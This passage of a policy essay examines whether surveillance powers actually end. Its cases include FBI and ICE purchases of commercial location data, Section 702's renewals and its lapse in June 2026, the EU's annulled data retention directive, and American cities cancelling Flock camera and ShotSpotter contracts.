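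Weather, shopping and game apps collect location data, as phone companies do, and advertising firms pass it on to data brokers, who sell access to searchable databases. Agencies have read *Carpenter* as applying to data the government demands but not to data it buys. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read the decision as requiring a warrant for commercial data. Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026) contrasts the warrant the Court required in Carpenter's case with the FBI's purchases from brokers.

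Defenders argue that it would be odd to forbid the FBI to buy what an advertiser or a foreign government can buy, and that nobody forces the seller. But this argument depends on the people in the database having agreed to the sale, and often they did not. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, finalised an order against Venntel, a broker that had supplied the Department of Homeland Security, after finding that it sold location data without consumers' consent. The reasoning in *Carpenter* also concerned how much the data reveals about a person's life, which does not change when the government pays for it.

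Bought location data is an imperfect substitute for phone-company records. It has gaps, covers only phones with certain apps, and usually lists a device number instead of a name. That number gives little protection, since where a phone is at night usually identifies its owner. Bought data is more powerful in one way, because an investigator can search an area and see every listed phone that was there without naming a suspect.

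The Department of Homeland Security stopped buying this data once, then started again. Its inspector general reported in September 2023 that three of its agencies, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), had broken federal law in buying and using location data. Staff shared passwords, supervisors never reviewed the search logs, and one employee used the data to track coworkers. ICE ended its purchases that year. In 2025 it gave the surveillance company Penlink a no-bid contract that included Webloc, a phone-tracking tool. In March, Senator Ron Wyden's office (2026) released a letter in which he and dozens of other members of Congress asked for a second investigation. They complained that ICE had cancelled a briefing on the subject the day before it was due. They also noted that the department still had not adopted the policy on commercial location data that the inspector general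 recommended in 2023.

The FBI's position changed in a similar way. Its director, Christopher Wray, told Congress in 2023 that the bureau was not then buying location data derived from internet advertising. The Washington Times (2026) reported that his successor, Kash Patel, confirmed to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 March 2026 that the bureau was buying such data and said it had produced "valuable intelligence". Wyden called the purchases a violation of the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches, while his Republican colleague Tom Cotton defended them. According to FedScoop (2026), when Patel was asked to promise that the FBI would stop buying Americans' location data, he replied that the bureau "uses all tools".

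Intelligence agencies have made their purchases of commercially available data more systematic. In January 2022 a panel of experts sent the Director of National Intelligence a report on this data, which ODNI kept classified until the following year (ODNI, 2022). The panel found that the agencies were collecting more and more of it without knowing how much they had, what types it included or what they were doing with it (Baumohl, 2023). By 2025 ODNI was looking for a contractor to build a shared portal, partly because disorganised buying wasted money (The Intercept, 2025). Lower costs and better records would make the practice easier to supervise, but also easier to continue.

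The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have required agencies to get a court order before buying certain kinds of data from brokers, including location data. The House passed it by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, despite the Biden administration's opposition, but the Senate never voted on it. Without a statute, some limits depend on an agency's own policy. The NSA had a policy of not buying Americans' phone locations, but Wyden (2026), in *Wyden Calls on Senate to Reform Mass Surveillance*, told the Senate that Joshua Rudd, the nominee to run the agency, would not commit to keeping it.

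On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court strengthened *Carpenter* in *Chatrie v. United States*, but it did not settle whether buying location data is also a search. Police looking for a bank robber had made Google hand over data on the phones near the scene. The data located a phone to within about 20 metres and recorded its position around 720 times a day, compared with about 101 times a day in Carpenter's case. The Court held that obtaining even a short period of this data was a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that police intrude on privacy "when they demand the information", which describes compulsion, not purchase. But she also rejected the idea that people who use their phones in ordinary ways are sharing private data with companies that may then pass it freely to the government. A defendant could use that passage to challenge the government's use of bought data.

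After the ruling, Don Bell of the Project On Government Oversight told CyberScoop that Congress still needed to outlaw warrantless data purchases. The agencies continued to buy data into the autumn. On 5 November, Sherman (2026) noted in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* that in September ODNI had published its first report on the intelligence agencies' purchases, with figures on sensitive data and spending. Sherman called on Congress to require the same of federal law enforcement. Better analysis also makes the data more useful to its buyers. Patel (2026), a lawyer unconnected to the FBI director's office, warns in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* that the Pentagon could use commercial language models to analyze purchased data about Americans.

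### Testing whether the function ended

It is hard to tell from a closed program's name whether its work has stopped. A better test is to describe the task the program performed, without naming any agency or law, and then ask whether anyone in government can still perform it.

| Case and task | What ended | What carried on, and under which law | How outsiders learned | Did the task end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
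| Total Information Awareness: find terrorist plots in many kinds of records | Poindexter's office and the plan for a single system | Research on the tools, in the classified intelligence budget, with a ban on domestic use | The 2003 law itself and press reports in 2006 | Never began at full scale; research continued |
| Email metadata: see who emails whom | Bulk collection inside the United States | Collection abroad under presidential order, and Section 702 | Snowden's documents and a freedom of information request in 2015 | Mostly not |
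| DEA call records: see who calls whom | The DEA's own database of international calls | Targeted subpoenas under drug law, and Hemisphere until at least 2024 | Press reports, a court filing and the inspector general | For suspects, no; for everyone else, largely yes |
| Phone locations: see where a phone has been | Demanding long location histories from phone companies without a warrant | Buying data from brokers, which no federal statute generally forbids | Contract records, an inspector general and Senate testimony | No, though the bought data has gaps |

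In the DEA row, whether the work continued after the program closed in 2013 depends on how the task is defined. The closure changed little for tracing a suspected trafficker's calls. But the DEA stopped keeping a list of everyone who phoned Mexico or Colombia, so millions of people with relatives abroad dropped out of a government database.

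## Do expiry dates and court rulings force governments to stop?

Most of the closures so far happened because someone chose to close a program, often with a substitute at hand. Under an expiry date, or sunset clause, a power ends unless its defenders find the votes to keep it. Similarly, a government that loses in court has to stop or write a new law. Congress has put an expiry date on Section 702 ever since it passed the law in 2008, and the European Union's highest court annulled the EU's rules on storing phone and internet records in 2014. Both cases have run long enough to show how governments respond.

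### How Section 702 collection works

Under Section 702, agencies choose their targets without a court order for each one, following procedures that the surveillance court approves. Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the court a certification that sets out how agencies will choose targets, handle what they collect and search it. The court can demand corrections or approve the certification for up to a year. The government can then direct American communications companies to help, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains.

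Each target must be a foreigner whom the government reasonably believes to be abroad. Analysts enter an email address or phone number that the target uses, and the companies supply the messages. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the community news site anoni.net.

The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on this collection, Michigan Public (2026) reported. That suggests agencies would miss it badly, but the figure comes from agencies that want the law renewed, and it doesn't show how much of the information they could have obtained another way.

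### The dispute over Americans' messages

Foreign targets also write to Americans, and the agencies collect both sides of the conversation. Officials call this incidental collection. The FBI, the CIA and the NSA can later search the stored messages for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant. Critics call these queries "backdoor searches", because the FBI would need a judge's approval to collect the same American's emails directly.

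The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that campaigns for a warrant rule, lists searches for protesters, 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, members of Congress and journalists. Defenders of the current system say the government doesn't need a warrant to read what it already lawfully holds. *Section 702*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, likens a query to an FBI request to the tax authority for a suspect's returns, and notes that the surveillance court has held four times that a query is not a separate search under the Fourth Amendment. The comparison is imperfect because taxpayers know they are sending their returns to the government, while an American who emails a cousin in Karachi doesn't know that the government may have a copy.

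In early 2025 a federal judge in New York became the first to hold that such queries can require a warrant, but she refused to throw out the evidence. The defendant, Agron Hasbajrami, was a Brooklyn man who had pleaded guilty to trying to support terrorism. The ruling was on appeal in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

The number of FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to about 57,000 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center, told Congress that the FBI had failed to track all its searches and that the true number might be much higher. Even if the count is right, we can learn little from it about whether the remaining searches are justified.

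### The renewals

Congress renewed Section 702 four times before 2026.

| When | New expiry date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | End of 2012 | Created the power |
| December 2012 | End of 2017 | None of substance |
| January 2018 | End of 2023 | Agencies had to adopt rules for searches, and the FBI needed a court order in some criminal cases |
| December 2023 | April 2024 | None; a short extension that passed inside the annual defence bill |
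| April 2024 | 20 April 2026 | Tighter rules for FBI searches, but more kinds of company had to help |

The warrant rule came closest to passing in April 2024, when the House split 212 to 212 on an amendment that would have required a warrant for most searches for Americans' messages. The tie defeated the amendment. Speaker Mike Johnson, who by custom seldom votes, voted against it. One changed vote would have put the rule in the House bill, although the Senate would still have had to accept it.

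The rest of the 2024 law both restricted and expanded surveillance. FBI staff now generally need a supervisor's or lawyer's approval before searching Section 702 data for an American, and the deputy director's approval to search for a politician or journalist. The law also banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target, which the NSA had already stopped in 2017. In return, the agencies were allowed to collect information about international drug trafficking and to use Section 702 to vet foreigners who want to travel to the United States. They can also now demand help from almost any service provider with access to communications equipment, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants.

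### Do expiry dates entrench powers?

In *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (2013), the legal scholar Emily Berman argued that expiry dates can help surveillance powers last. Legislators who would refuse a permanent power may accept a temporary one. By the time the power comes up for renewal, agencies have built their work around it and warn of danger if it ends. Each renewal then lets officials claim that Congress has reviewed the power again and approved it. Most of the Patriot Act's temporary powers went through these steps and became permanent.

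Section 702 fits the argument fairly well up to 2024. Congress never let it lapse, and it covered more companies and subjects after the 2024 renewal than in 2008. A deadline also gives the agencies a chance to ask for more powers, since a bill that has to pass can include their requests as well as their critics'.

Supporters of sunset clauses argue that they force agencies to disclose information and bargain. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has made nearly all its changes to Section 702 while renewing it. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a strong supporter of the law, says in a fact sheet that the 2024 renewal made more than 50 reforms and that 147 House Democrats voted for it. But CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) found that the law's supporters and critics disagreed about how much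 difference those changes had made.

The deadline may have reduced FBI searches more than the text of the law did. More than half of the fall between 2022 and 2024 came before the renewal passed, while the bureau was trying to persuade a sceptical Congress to approve it. The renewal then made the bureau's new internal approval rules compulsory. The FBI might have tightened its rules anyway after the surveillance court criticised it. But intelligence collection abroad under presidential order has no expiry date to give Congress a regular occasion to impose comparable rules, and Congress has never done so.

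Berman seems right that expiry dates make powers easier to create, and the reply seems right about their effect once a power exists. A permanent Section 702 would probably have fewer limits today. A bill without an expiry date might not have passed in 2008, though some other version surely would have.

### The lapse of June 2026

The phone-records authority had few defenders when it lapsed in 2020, because the program had achieved little. Section 702 still had the support of the President, the intelligence agencies and the leaders of both intelligence committees when it was due to expire in April 2026.

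| Date | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Extensions of five years and 18 months | The House rejected both |
| 17 April | Extension to 30 April | Passed |
| 29 April | Three years, with tougher penalties for misuse | The House passed it by 235 to 191; the Senate rejected it |
| 30 April | Extension to 12 June | Passed; the House vote was 261 to 111 |
| 5 June | Motion to take up a renewal bill in the Senate | Failed |
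| 11 June | Extension to 2 July | The House rejected it by 198 to 218 |

In April, Johnson lost twice in one night because he refused to give privacy-minded conservative Republicans a warrant rule, as the Washington Examiner's *The weekslong FISA battle that ended in an overnight defeat* (2026) recounts. The three-year bill that the House passed two weeks later had no warrant rule either. It required the FBI to write a statement about its searches for Americans' information and increased the penalties for abuse, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026).

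Senator Ron Wyden could have delayed both short extensions and used that threat to bargain. According to KION, he said he let the first go ahead because House colleagues had assured him it made reform more likely. In return for the second, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, wrote to the administration asking it to declassify a surveillance court ruling from March, according to Fox News' *Congress extends controversial spy law for 45 days*. The letter asked for publication within 15 days, but the ruling was still secret in December. The deadline produced a promise to seek disclosure, but the administration could ignore the request once the extension had passed.

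The June votes also went wrong because, early that month, President Trump chose Bill Pulte, who ran the federal housing finance regulator, as acting Director of National Intelligence. An EFF article on Techdirt pointed out that the 2004 law that created the post requires "extensive national security expertise". The Director signs the Section 702 certifications, so the choice affected who would control this surveillance power. Democrats opposed any extension after the announcement, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). In the Senate, seven Republicans also voted against taking up the bill, according to Knox's *Seven Republicans vote against FISA extension after bipartisan plan blows up* (2026). The majority leader, John Thune, had warned Democrats that sinking the deal over Pulte was "really risky".

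The House then rejected a three-week extension, with 19 Republicans joining 199 Democrats in voting no (McKinnon 2026, *Spy Power Extension Fails as Conservatives Demand Privacy Reforms*). The Congressional Record shows that the House took up the bill under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, which was 278 of the 416 members voting. Even with all 19 Republican rebels, the bill would have had only 217 votes, so it also needed at least 61 of the Democrats who voted no. The 30 April extension had passed 261 to 111, just over two thirds, with help from Democrats. The quarrel over Pulte, which had turned Democrats against any extension, therefore probably decided the June vote. House members left for a recess, and the law expired for the first time at midnight on 12 June.

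### Why collection continues

The lapse did not stop the collection. Under the transition rules of the 2008 law, any order or directive in force when the power expires stays in force until its own end date. In March 2026, a month before the original deadline, the surveillance court approved a one-year certification, which the Brennan Center calculates will run until 17 March 2027. The agencies can therefore keep collecting, and even add new targets, for about nine months after the lapse.

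The companies have little reason to resist. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the rules protecting them from lawsuits still apply to existing directives, and that the court can hold a company in contempt for refusing to comply. Congress passed Section 702's predecessor as a stopgap in August 2007 and let it expire in February 2008. The court later ruled, in the case that Yahoo lost, that directives issued under that law still bound the companies. Congress passed Section 702 in July 2008, when authorisations under the old law could still have had weeks to run.

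The transition rules also help explain why Congress let the law lapse. On the record, 218 members voted against an extension, despite the risk of being blamed for an attack. Because the agencies were still collecting, an attack that summer would have been hard to trace to the vote, and Democrats could have answered that the President had caused the trouble by choosing Pulte. In WNYC's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed — now what?*, Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, said that the lapse was clearly not a "horrific risk", but that it was irresponsible for Congress to accept any avoidable risk. If the expiry date had ended collection at once, Congress would probably have found the votes for another extension.

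March 2027 is a more serious deadline. Without a new law, the agencies would again need individual court orders for surveillance inside the United States, and would have to show probable cause that each target was a foreign power or its agent. If they applied for all 349,823 targets, each of the court's 11 judges would have to decide roughly 87 cases a day, every day of the year. Many targets would not qualify, since a foreigner can have useful information without working for a government or a terrorist group. The President can authorise some surveillance without a court order, but only of channels used exclusively by foreign powers, which excludes ordinary email accounts.

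Some senators sought a substitute before the law expired. On 6 June, Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, urging him to have the intelligence agencies identify the targets they might lose and other ways of collecting on them, and to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. The agencies had found a substitute before, when they moved email metadata collection abroad after the surveillance court tightened its rules. Collection abroad would not replace everything, because much of the value of Section 702 comes from making American companies hand over complete accounts.

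### The attempt to renew it in the defence bill

Democrats won a House majority in the November midterm elections, and supporters of Section 702 in both parties wanted to renew it before the new members arrived in January. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told Politico that the plan was to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Himes, who is likely to chair the House Intelligence Committee next year, told The Hill he was in a hurry because in early 2027 "it's going to be a very different 702". Warner was also pressing for a quick renewal (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

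Congressional leaders have used the defence bill to extend Section 702 before, in December 2023, when they kept it in force into April with no reforms. Punchbowl News' *Clean FISA extension to ride on NDAA* described the plan while they were negotiating the bill. Attaching a disputed power to a bill that pays soldiers weakens the effect of an expiry date, because a member who objects to the surveillance has to vote against the legal basis for the whole defence budget. It also protects supporters from a separate recorded vote.

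Twenty-seven groups, including the ACLU and the Brennan Center, sent congressional leaders a letter of protest on 12 November. *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), by Demand Progress, the campaign group that organised the letter, said that reformers would have more leverage in the next Congress. Himes, who opposes the reformers, agrees, so this is probably right. Guariglia (2026), in *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill*, warned that Congress might instead attach the renewal to a government funding bill.

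The anoni.net article, published on 4 December, reports the negotiations only up to 18 November, when House and Senate negotiators had not settled whether to include Section 702 in the defence bill. By then the expiry date had not ended any surveillance, but it had stopped Johnson from passing a long renewal on his terms in April and given critics a chance to bargain under a friendlier majority. They will lose that chance if the defence bill renews the old law, and the lapse will have been only a temporary gap in the law.

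### The European directive and its annulment

Courts don't need votes, so they might stop programs that legislators are afraid to touch. The European Union adopted its Data Retention Directive in March 2006, after the bombings in Madrid and London. It required member states to pass laws making phone and internet companies keep metadata about every customer, including where mobile phones were, for between six months and two years, so that the police could use it to investigate serious crime.

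Between 2009 and 2011, constitutional courts in Romania, Germany and the Czech Republic struck down their countries' laws implementing the EU's Data Retention Directive. The campaign group Digital Rights Ireland and about 11,000 Austrians challenged the directive itself. On 8 April 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, declared it invalid from the day it took effect.

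The judges accepted that fighting serious crime was a proper aim and that the records could help. But they objected that companies had to store data on practically the whole population of Europe, including people with no link to any crime and lawyers and others who owe their clients secrecy. They also objected that the directive didn't require a court to approve police access, gave no criteria for deciding how long to keep the data, between six months and two years, and let companies store it outside the EU.

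After the judgment, governments no longer had to require storage, but each country's own law remained in force, and opponents had to defeat those laws one at a time. In Sweden, the phone company Tele2 announced almost at once that it would stop keeping the records. The Swedish regulator ordered it to start again, and Tele2 challenged the order in court. Britain's government feared that its companies would also stop, and in July 2014 Parliament passed a replacement law in four days.

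The British law was due to expire at the end of 2016 and also faced a court challenge from two MPs, the Conservative David Davis and Labour's Tom Watson. The Court of Justice joined their case to Tele2's, and Davis withdrew when he became a minister in July 2016. On 21 December the court ruled that EU law forbids storing everyone's records to fight crime, although governments may require companies to store records of people or places with some connection to serious crime. The British law was due to expire ten days later, and Parliament had already replaced it with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which had no general expiry date and let ministers order the storage of internet connection records as well. After another defeat, in the English High Court in 2018, the government kept the power to order storage but restricted access for crime-fighting to serious offences and moved most approvals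 to a new independent office.

### What the member states did

Other governments responded to the rulings in different ways.

| Country | Response | What happened to general storage |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | A 2015 law required ten weeks' storage of call and internet records and four weeks' of location data | The regulator stopped enforcing it in 2017, and the Court of Justice ruled against it in 2022 |
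| France | The highest administrative court accepted a national security justification in 2021 | It continued, under a government order that has to be renewed each year |
| Belgium | After its constitutional court annulled two laws, Parliament passed a third in 2022 that covers areas with high rates of serious crime | Critics expected the areas to cover most of the country |
| Ireland | A 2022 law lets a judge order general storage for up to a year on national security grounds | It continued on a new legal basis |

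France and Ireland used an exception that the Court of Justice itself had created. In October 2020, in cases from France, Belgium and Britain, the court said that a government facing a serious, genuine threat to national security could order companies to keep everyone's records for a limited, renewable period, subject to review by a court or independent body. French officials argued that the terrorist threat had met that test for years. Once companies held the records for security reasons, the French court let police investigating serious crime order them to preserve and hand over particular records. Police could therefore still use the stored records to investigate serious crime, although EU law forbade storing everyone's records for that purpose.

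Graham Dwyer, who was convicted of murder in Ireland in 2015 partly on phone location records, argued that the country should not have made companies keep them. In April 2022 the EU Court of Justice agreed that even a murder investigation cannot justify storing everyone's location data, and said that police may not use the national security exception to get it. But it left Irish judges to decide whether the evidence was admissible, and in 2024 the Irish Supreme Court upheld his conviction.

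Germany came closest to stopping. In June 2017 a court in Münster ruled for a small internet provider, SpaceNet, and within days the regulator announced that it would not enforce the storage duty against anyone. German companies have since kept only the data they need for their own purposes, such as billing, often for no more than a few days. Germany had also gone without compulsory storage after its constitutional court's ruling in 2010. A study for the government by the Max Planck Institute for criminal law, published in 2012, found no sign that the police had solved fewer crimes as a result. The comparison was rough, because companies still held some records and most crimes leave no useful phone trail. But it gave officials some evidence that the police could manage without compulsory storage, and people defending the closure of a surveillance program usually lack such evidence.

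### Big Brother Watch and bulk interception

The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, took a softer line in *Big Brother Watch*, its 2021 judgment on British interception. Campaign groups and journalists had brought the case after the Snowden disclosures, arguing that intercepting the traffic on whole cables, most of it from people whom nobody suspected, could never be proportionate. The judges disagreed, holding that governments have wide discretion to decide whether they need bulk interception to find unknown threats, and that its legality depends on whether safeguards apply from start to finish.

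Britain failed that test on three points. A minister, rather than someone independent of the government, approved the warrants. The applications did not describe the types of search term that analysts would use. Analysts could also search for a named person without first getting internal approval. The judges separately found that journalists' confidential material had too little protection.

One judge, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, objected that the majority had opened the way to a European Big Brother. The judgment required little change from Britain because it concerned a law from 2000 that the Investigatory Powers Act had already replaced. Under the newer law, a senior judge has to approve a minister's decision to issue a bulk warrant. The interception continued under these better rules, and in 2023 the government added a requirement for independent approval before the agencies can search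 for or keep journalists' confidential material.

The two European courts differ on surveillance for fighting crime, but they reached similar results on national security, where both now let governments collect data about everyone if someone independent checks on them. A government that has lost a case over data stored to fight crime therefore has a strong incentive to say it stores the same data for national security.

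### The Commission's plans

The Court of Justice has also retreated on internet addresses, the numbers that identify a device or household online. In April 2024 the full court allowed France to have providers store them to catch people who share copyrighted films, provided the companies keep them separate from other records so that nobody can reconstruct a person's browsing. Ten years earlier it had annulled a data-storage law meant to fight terrorism and serious crime. The best argument for the change is that the addresses reveal much less about each person than the data stored under the earlier law, but the offence is also far less serious.

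That ruling showed governments what kind of law might survive a court challenge. In 2024 an expert group advising the EU's institutions recommended common storage rules for messaging services as well as phone companies. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published a roadmap on police access to data in June 2025 and began assessing the case for new rules. That year Germany's new coalition agreed to require providers to keep internet addresses for three months.

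The 2014 judgment led Germany to stop storing records for several years, Belgium to narrow its rules, and France and Ireland to change their legal grounds. A new EU law would require every member state to store at least some records again, including those that have managed without.

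## Do cities give up surveillance tools more readily than national governments?

European governments that lost in court often found another legal ground for storing the same records. American cities have a simpler way to stop using surveillance tools, because they get much of the equipment from companies under contracts that last a few years. When a contract runs out, the city has to decide, usually in public, whether to renew it. Most cities renew, but by late 2026 several hundred had cancelled a contract or let one lapse.

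### Why stopping is easier for a city

Residents can see a camera on a pole and can often find out who is using it. In Pflugerville, a suburb of Austin, Texas, Sam Aly filed a public records request about the city's licence-plate cameras. The response showed that outside police agencies had searched the city's data 1.6 million times (Petrovich, 2026, *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface*). The city manager had staff cover the lenses, and on 25 August 2026 the council voted unanimously to cancel the deal. By contrast, Americans learned that the NSA held their phone records only through Edward Snowden's disclosures.

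Fewer people also have to agree to end a surveillance program in a city than in a national government. San Diego's plate-reader program ended in November 2026 on the votes of seven council members, who had just heard several hours of complaints from their constituents. City contracts are usually small by national standards, so few local jobs depend on them.

Fear of blame also affects city councillors differently from national politicians. Crimes happen every week with or without cameras, so opponents can rarely blame a particular crime on a cancelled surveillance contract. A single burglary doesn't end a councillor's career, but a long rise in violent crime can. The blame model therefore predicts that cities will drop surveillance tools when crime is falling and want them back when it rises, which is roughly what happened with facial recognition.

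### Facial-recognition bans and their reversals

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own agencies from using facial recognition. Oakland and Berkeley followed that year, Boston and Portland, Oregon, in 2020, and Minneapolis in early 2021. Most of these cities gave up little. San Francisco's police, for example, said they were not using the software when the ban passed.

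Murders rose almost 30 percent nationally in 2020 and stayed high for two years. During that period, three well-known limits on police use of surveillance tools weakened or disappeared.

| Place | Limit | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | From July 2021, local police needed the legislature's permission to use facial recognition | The legislature gave permission from July 2022, with an accuracy test and a rule that a match alone can't justify an arrest |
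| New Orleans | The council banned it in December 2020 | In July 2022 the council allowed searches for suspects in violent crimes |
| California | A three-year ban on its use in police body cameras began in 2020 | The ban expired at the start of 2023 because legislators did not renew it |

California's ban shows that an expiry date can also end a limit on surveillance. The police there had only to wait.

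The New Orleans council reversed its ban on facial recognition because of a wave of murders, but the software did little to help at first. Politico obtained records of the first 15 searches that went ahead, between late 2022 and the summer of 2023. Nine produced no match, and three of the six matches were wrong, though the sample is tiny.

### ShotSpotter in Chicago

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that detects gunfire, estimates where it came from and alerts the police. Chicago's contract cost about $49 million from 2018. In 2021 the city's inspector general examined about 50,000 alerts and found that officers recorded evidence of a gun crime in only 9 percent of them. The company replied that a shooter can get away without leaving evidence. That is true, but it also means nobody could tell how many of the other alerts were real.

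When Brandon Johnson ran for mayor of Chicago in 2023, he promised to end the city's contract for ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire. In February 2024 he announced that he would end it, but he paid to extend it through the summer, when shootings usually peak. In September the council voted 33 to 14 to let the police superintendent keep the system. Johnson refused, and the company switched the microphones off later that month. Many of the council members who defended the system represented the neighbourhoods with the most shootings, where residents don't always call the police when they hear gunfire.

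Researchers disagreed about what Chicago would lose by giving up gunshot detection. The criminologist Eric Piza and colleagues found that the technology brought police to the scene faster in Chicago and Kansas City but did not reduce gun violence or help them solve more shootings. The University of Chicago Crime Lab estimated that getting help to victims faster might save about 85 lives a year. That estimate rests on assumptions about ambulance times and survival, but Piza's comparison may be too coarse to detect a few dozen lives saved in a city with hundreds of murders. If the system saved even half as many lives as the Crime Lab estimated, it was well worth its price.

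Murders in Chicago then fell sharply in 2025, as they did in most big American cities. The drop is weak evidence about ShotSpotter's effect, but it spared Johnson the blame he would probably have faced if murders had risen.

### The Flock cancellations

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017, sells cameras that photograph passing vehicles and record each one's license plate and appearance, along with the place and time. Police can search their own records and those of other agencies that share data. Michigan Public reported in February 2026 that Flock had contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies.

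Cancellations of contracts for Flock's surveillance cameras were rare until 2025. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, counted 82 between 2021 and the end of May 2026, almost half of them since January. Secure Justice, an Oakland group that campaigns against surveillance, had counted 214 by late August, 90 of them that month, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). WSB-TV's *Flock lays off 391 employees after nearly 300 agencies cancel* (2026) reported that by early December the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, had counted more than 280 law enforcement agencies that had cancelled or declined to renew.

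That is about one agency in twenty. The counts come from campaigners and aren't fully comparable, because the Secure Justice tracker also includes suspensions and dates each entry by the vote or announcement, which may come before the cameras are turned off. If the counts are treated as comparable, they suggest that the pace slowed after August, with fewer than 70 additions in the next three months.

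Flock says new city partnerships outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one in 2026. It hasn't published the number of new customers, and "non-renewals" may leave out cities that cancelled in the middle of a contract. But the company cut 391 of its 1,409 jobs on 2 December after growing more slowly than it expected, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce* (2026).

Several things set off the cancellations:

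- Immigration enforcement frightened residents, who feared that local data was helping federal agents to find people to deport.
- Outsiders had searched the data. Mountain View, California, ended its contract in February 2026 after discovering unauthorised access, as Lee (2026), in *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras*, recounts.
- Police officers misused the system. A grand jury in Lufkin, Texas, indicted one officer on 100 felony charges, according to Smalley (2026), in *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*.
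- Contract terms worried some buyers. The Los Angeles police declined to renew in July because the terms gave Flock ownership of the data, though they were still negotiating in September.

Bad publicity from elsewhere also helped turn cities away from Flock. Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, cut ties with Flock after running a Super Bowl advertisement that Flock had no part in. Gioino (2026) reported in *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* that Boston, Flagstaff and Santa Clara had suspended or ended their contracts by early March.

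Opposition came from both parties, which is unusual for a dispute about policing. Left-leaning Tempe, Arizona, switched off its cameras on 26 August, and the nearby conservative town of Cave Creek did the same three hours later, according to Fortune (2026). Each side had its own reason for alarm, since a Texas sheriff's office had reportedly used the camera network to look for a woman who had an abortion, and federal agents had reportedly used it to identify people at a gun show.

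Voters have had a direct say in a few places. In League City, a suburb of Houston, 25,436 people voted on 3 November against keeping the city's Flock cameras and 21,673 voted for them (Percival, 2026, *Voters in Texas city rejects Flock cameras*). The vote was advisory, but the council had already resolved to cover or remove the cameras within 72 hours of certifying a "no". Still, 46 percent voted to keep them, so a council chamber full of opponents can overstate how many residents object.

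### What the police lose

Police departments say plate readers solve crimes, and cities that give them up often agree. Stieber (2026) reports in *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras* that Tempe said its cameras had helped officers solve crimes, but that misuse in Arizona and elsewhere had raised concerns about the risks. Tempe gave up a tool it believed was useful, whereas the NSA gave up its phone records only after they had proved nearly useless.

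It is harder to say how useful plate readers are. Flock published a study in 2024 claiming that its technology helped to solve about 10 percent of reported crime in the United States, but one of the academics who oversaw it later expressed doubts about the data. Independent studies have reported more modest results. Christopher Koper and Cynthia Lum, criminologists at George Mason University, found signs that agencies with many readers solved somewhat more car thefts and robberies. A randomised trial that Lum and colleagues ran in two Virginia jurisdictions found that sending patrol cars with plate readers into high-crime areas did not reduce crime there. The trial tested mobile readers and short patrols, so it is weak evidence about fixed cameras that let a detective trace a car after a murder.

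Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared 268 American cities and found that murder fell more in those that adopted facial recognition. Those cities may also have been changing their policing in other ways, so the comparison can't show that the software caused the larger fall.

Errors are an argument against surveillance tools. A Los Angeles audit found that police had investigated 161 car owners in two months because Flock had wrongly flagged their vehicles as stolen. Misuse is harder to measure than error. In Hall County, Georgia, the sheriff's office reviewed 758 searches and flagged 85 for a closer look, but some of those turned out to be for murder inquiries and other legitimate work.

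### Ordinances that require a vote

Some cities review surveillance tools before a contract expires. In 2016 the ACLU and its allies began promoting local laws that require police to get the council's approval before they buy or use surveillance technology. Santa Clara County, California, passed the first that year, and about two dozen places now have one. Agencies usually have to publish a policy for each tool and report every year on its use.

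City councils approve most of the surveillance tools put before them. San Diego is the best-documented recent case. In 2016 the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors to track traffic and parking, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article republished by PANA. The police took more than a year to realise that about 3,000 of the streetlights had cameras. Detectives began using the footage in 2018, including to investigate a fatal shooting at a restaurant, and it later helped convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man. Protests led the city to switch the cameras off in 2020, and the council later passed an ordinance requiring approval for surveillance tools.

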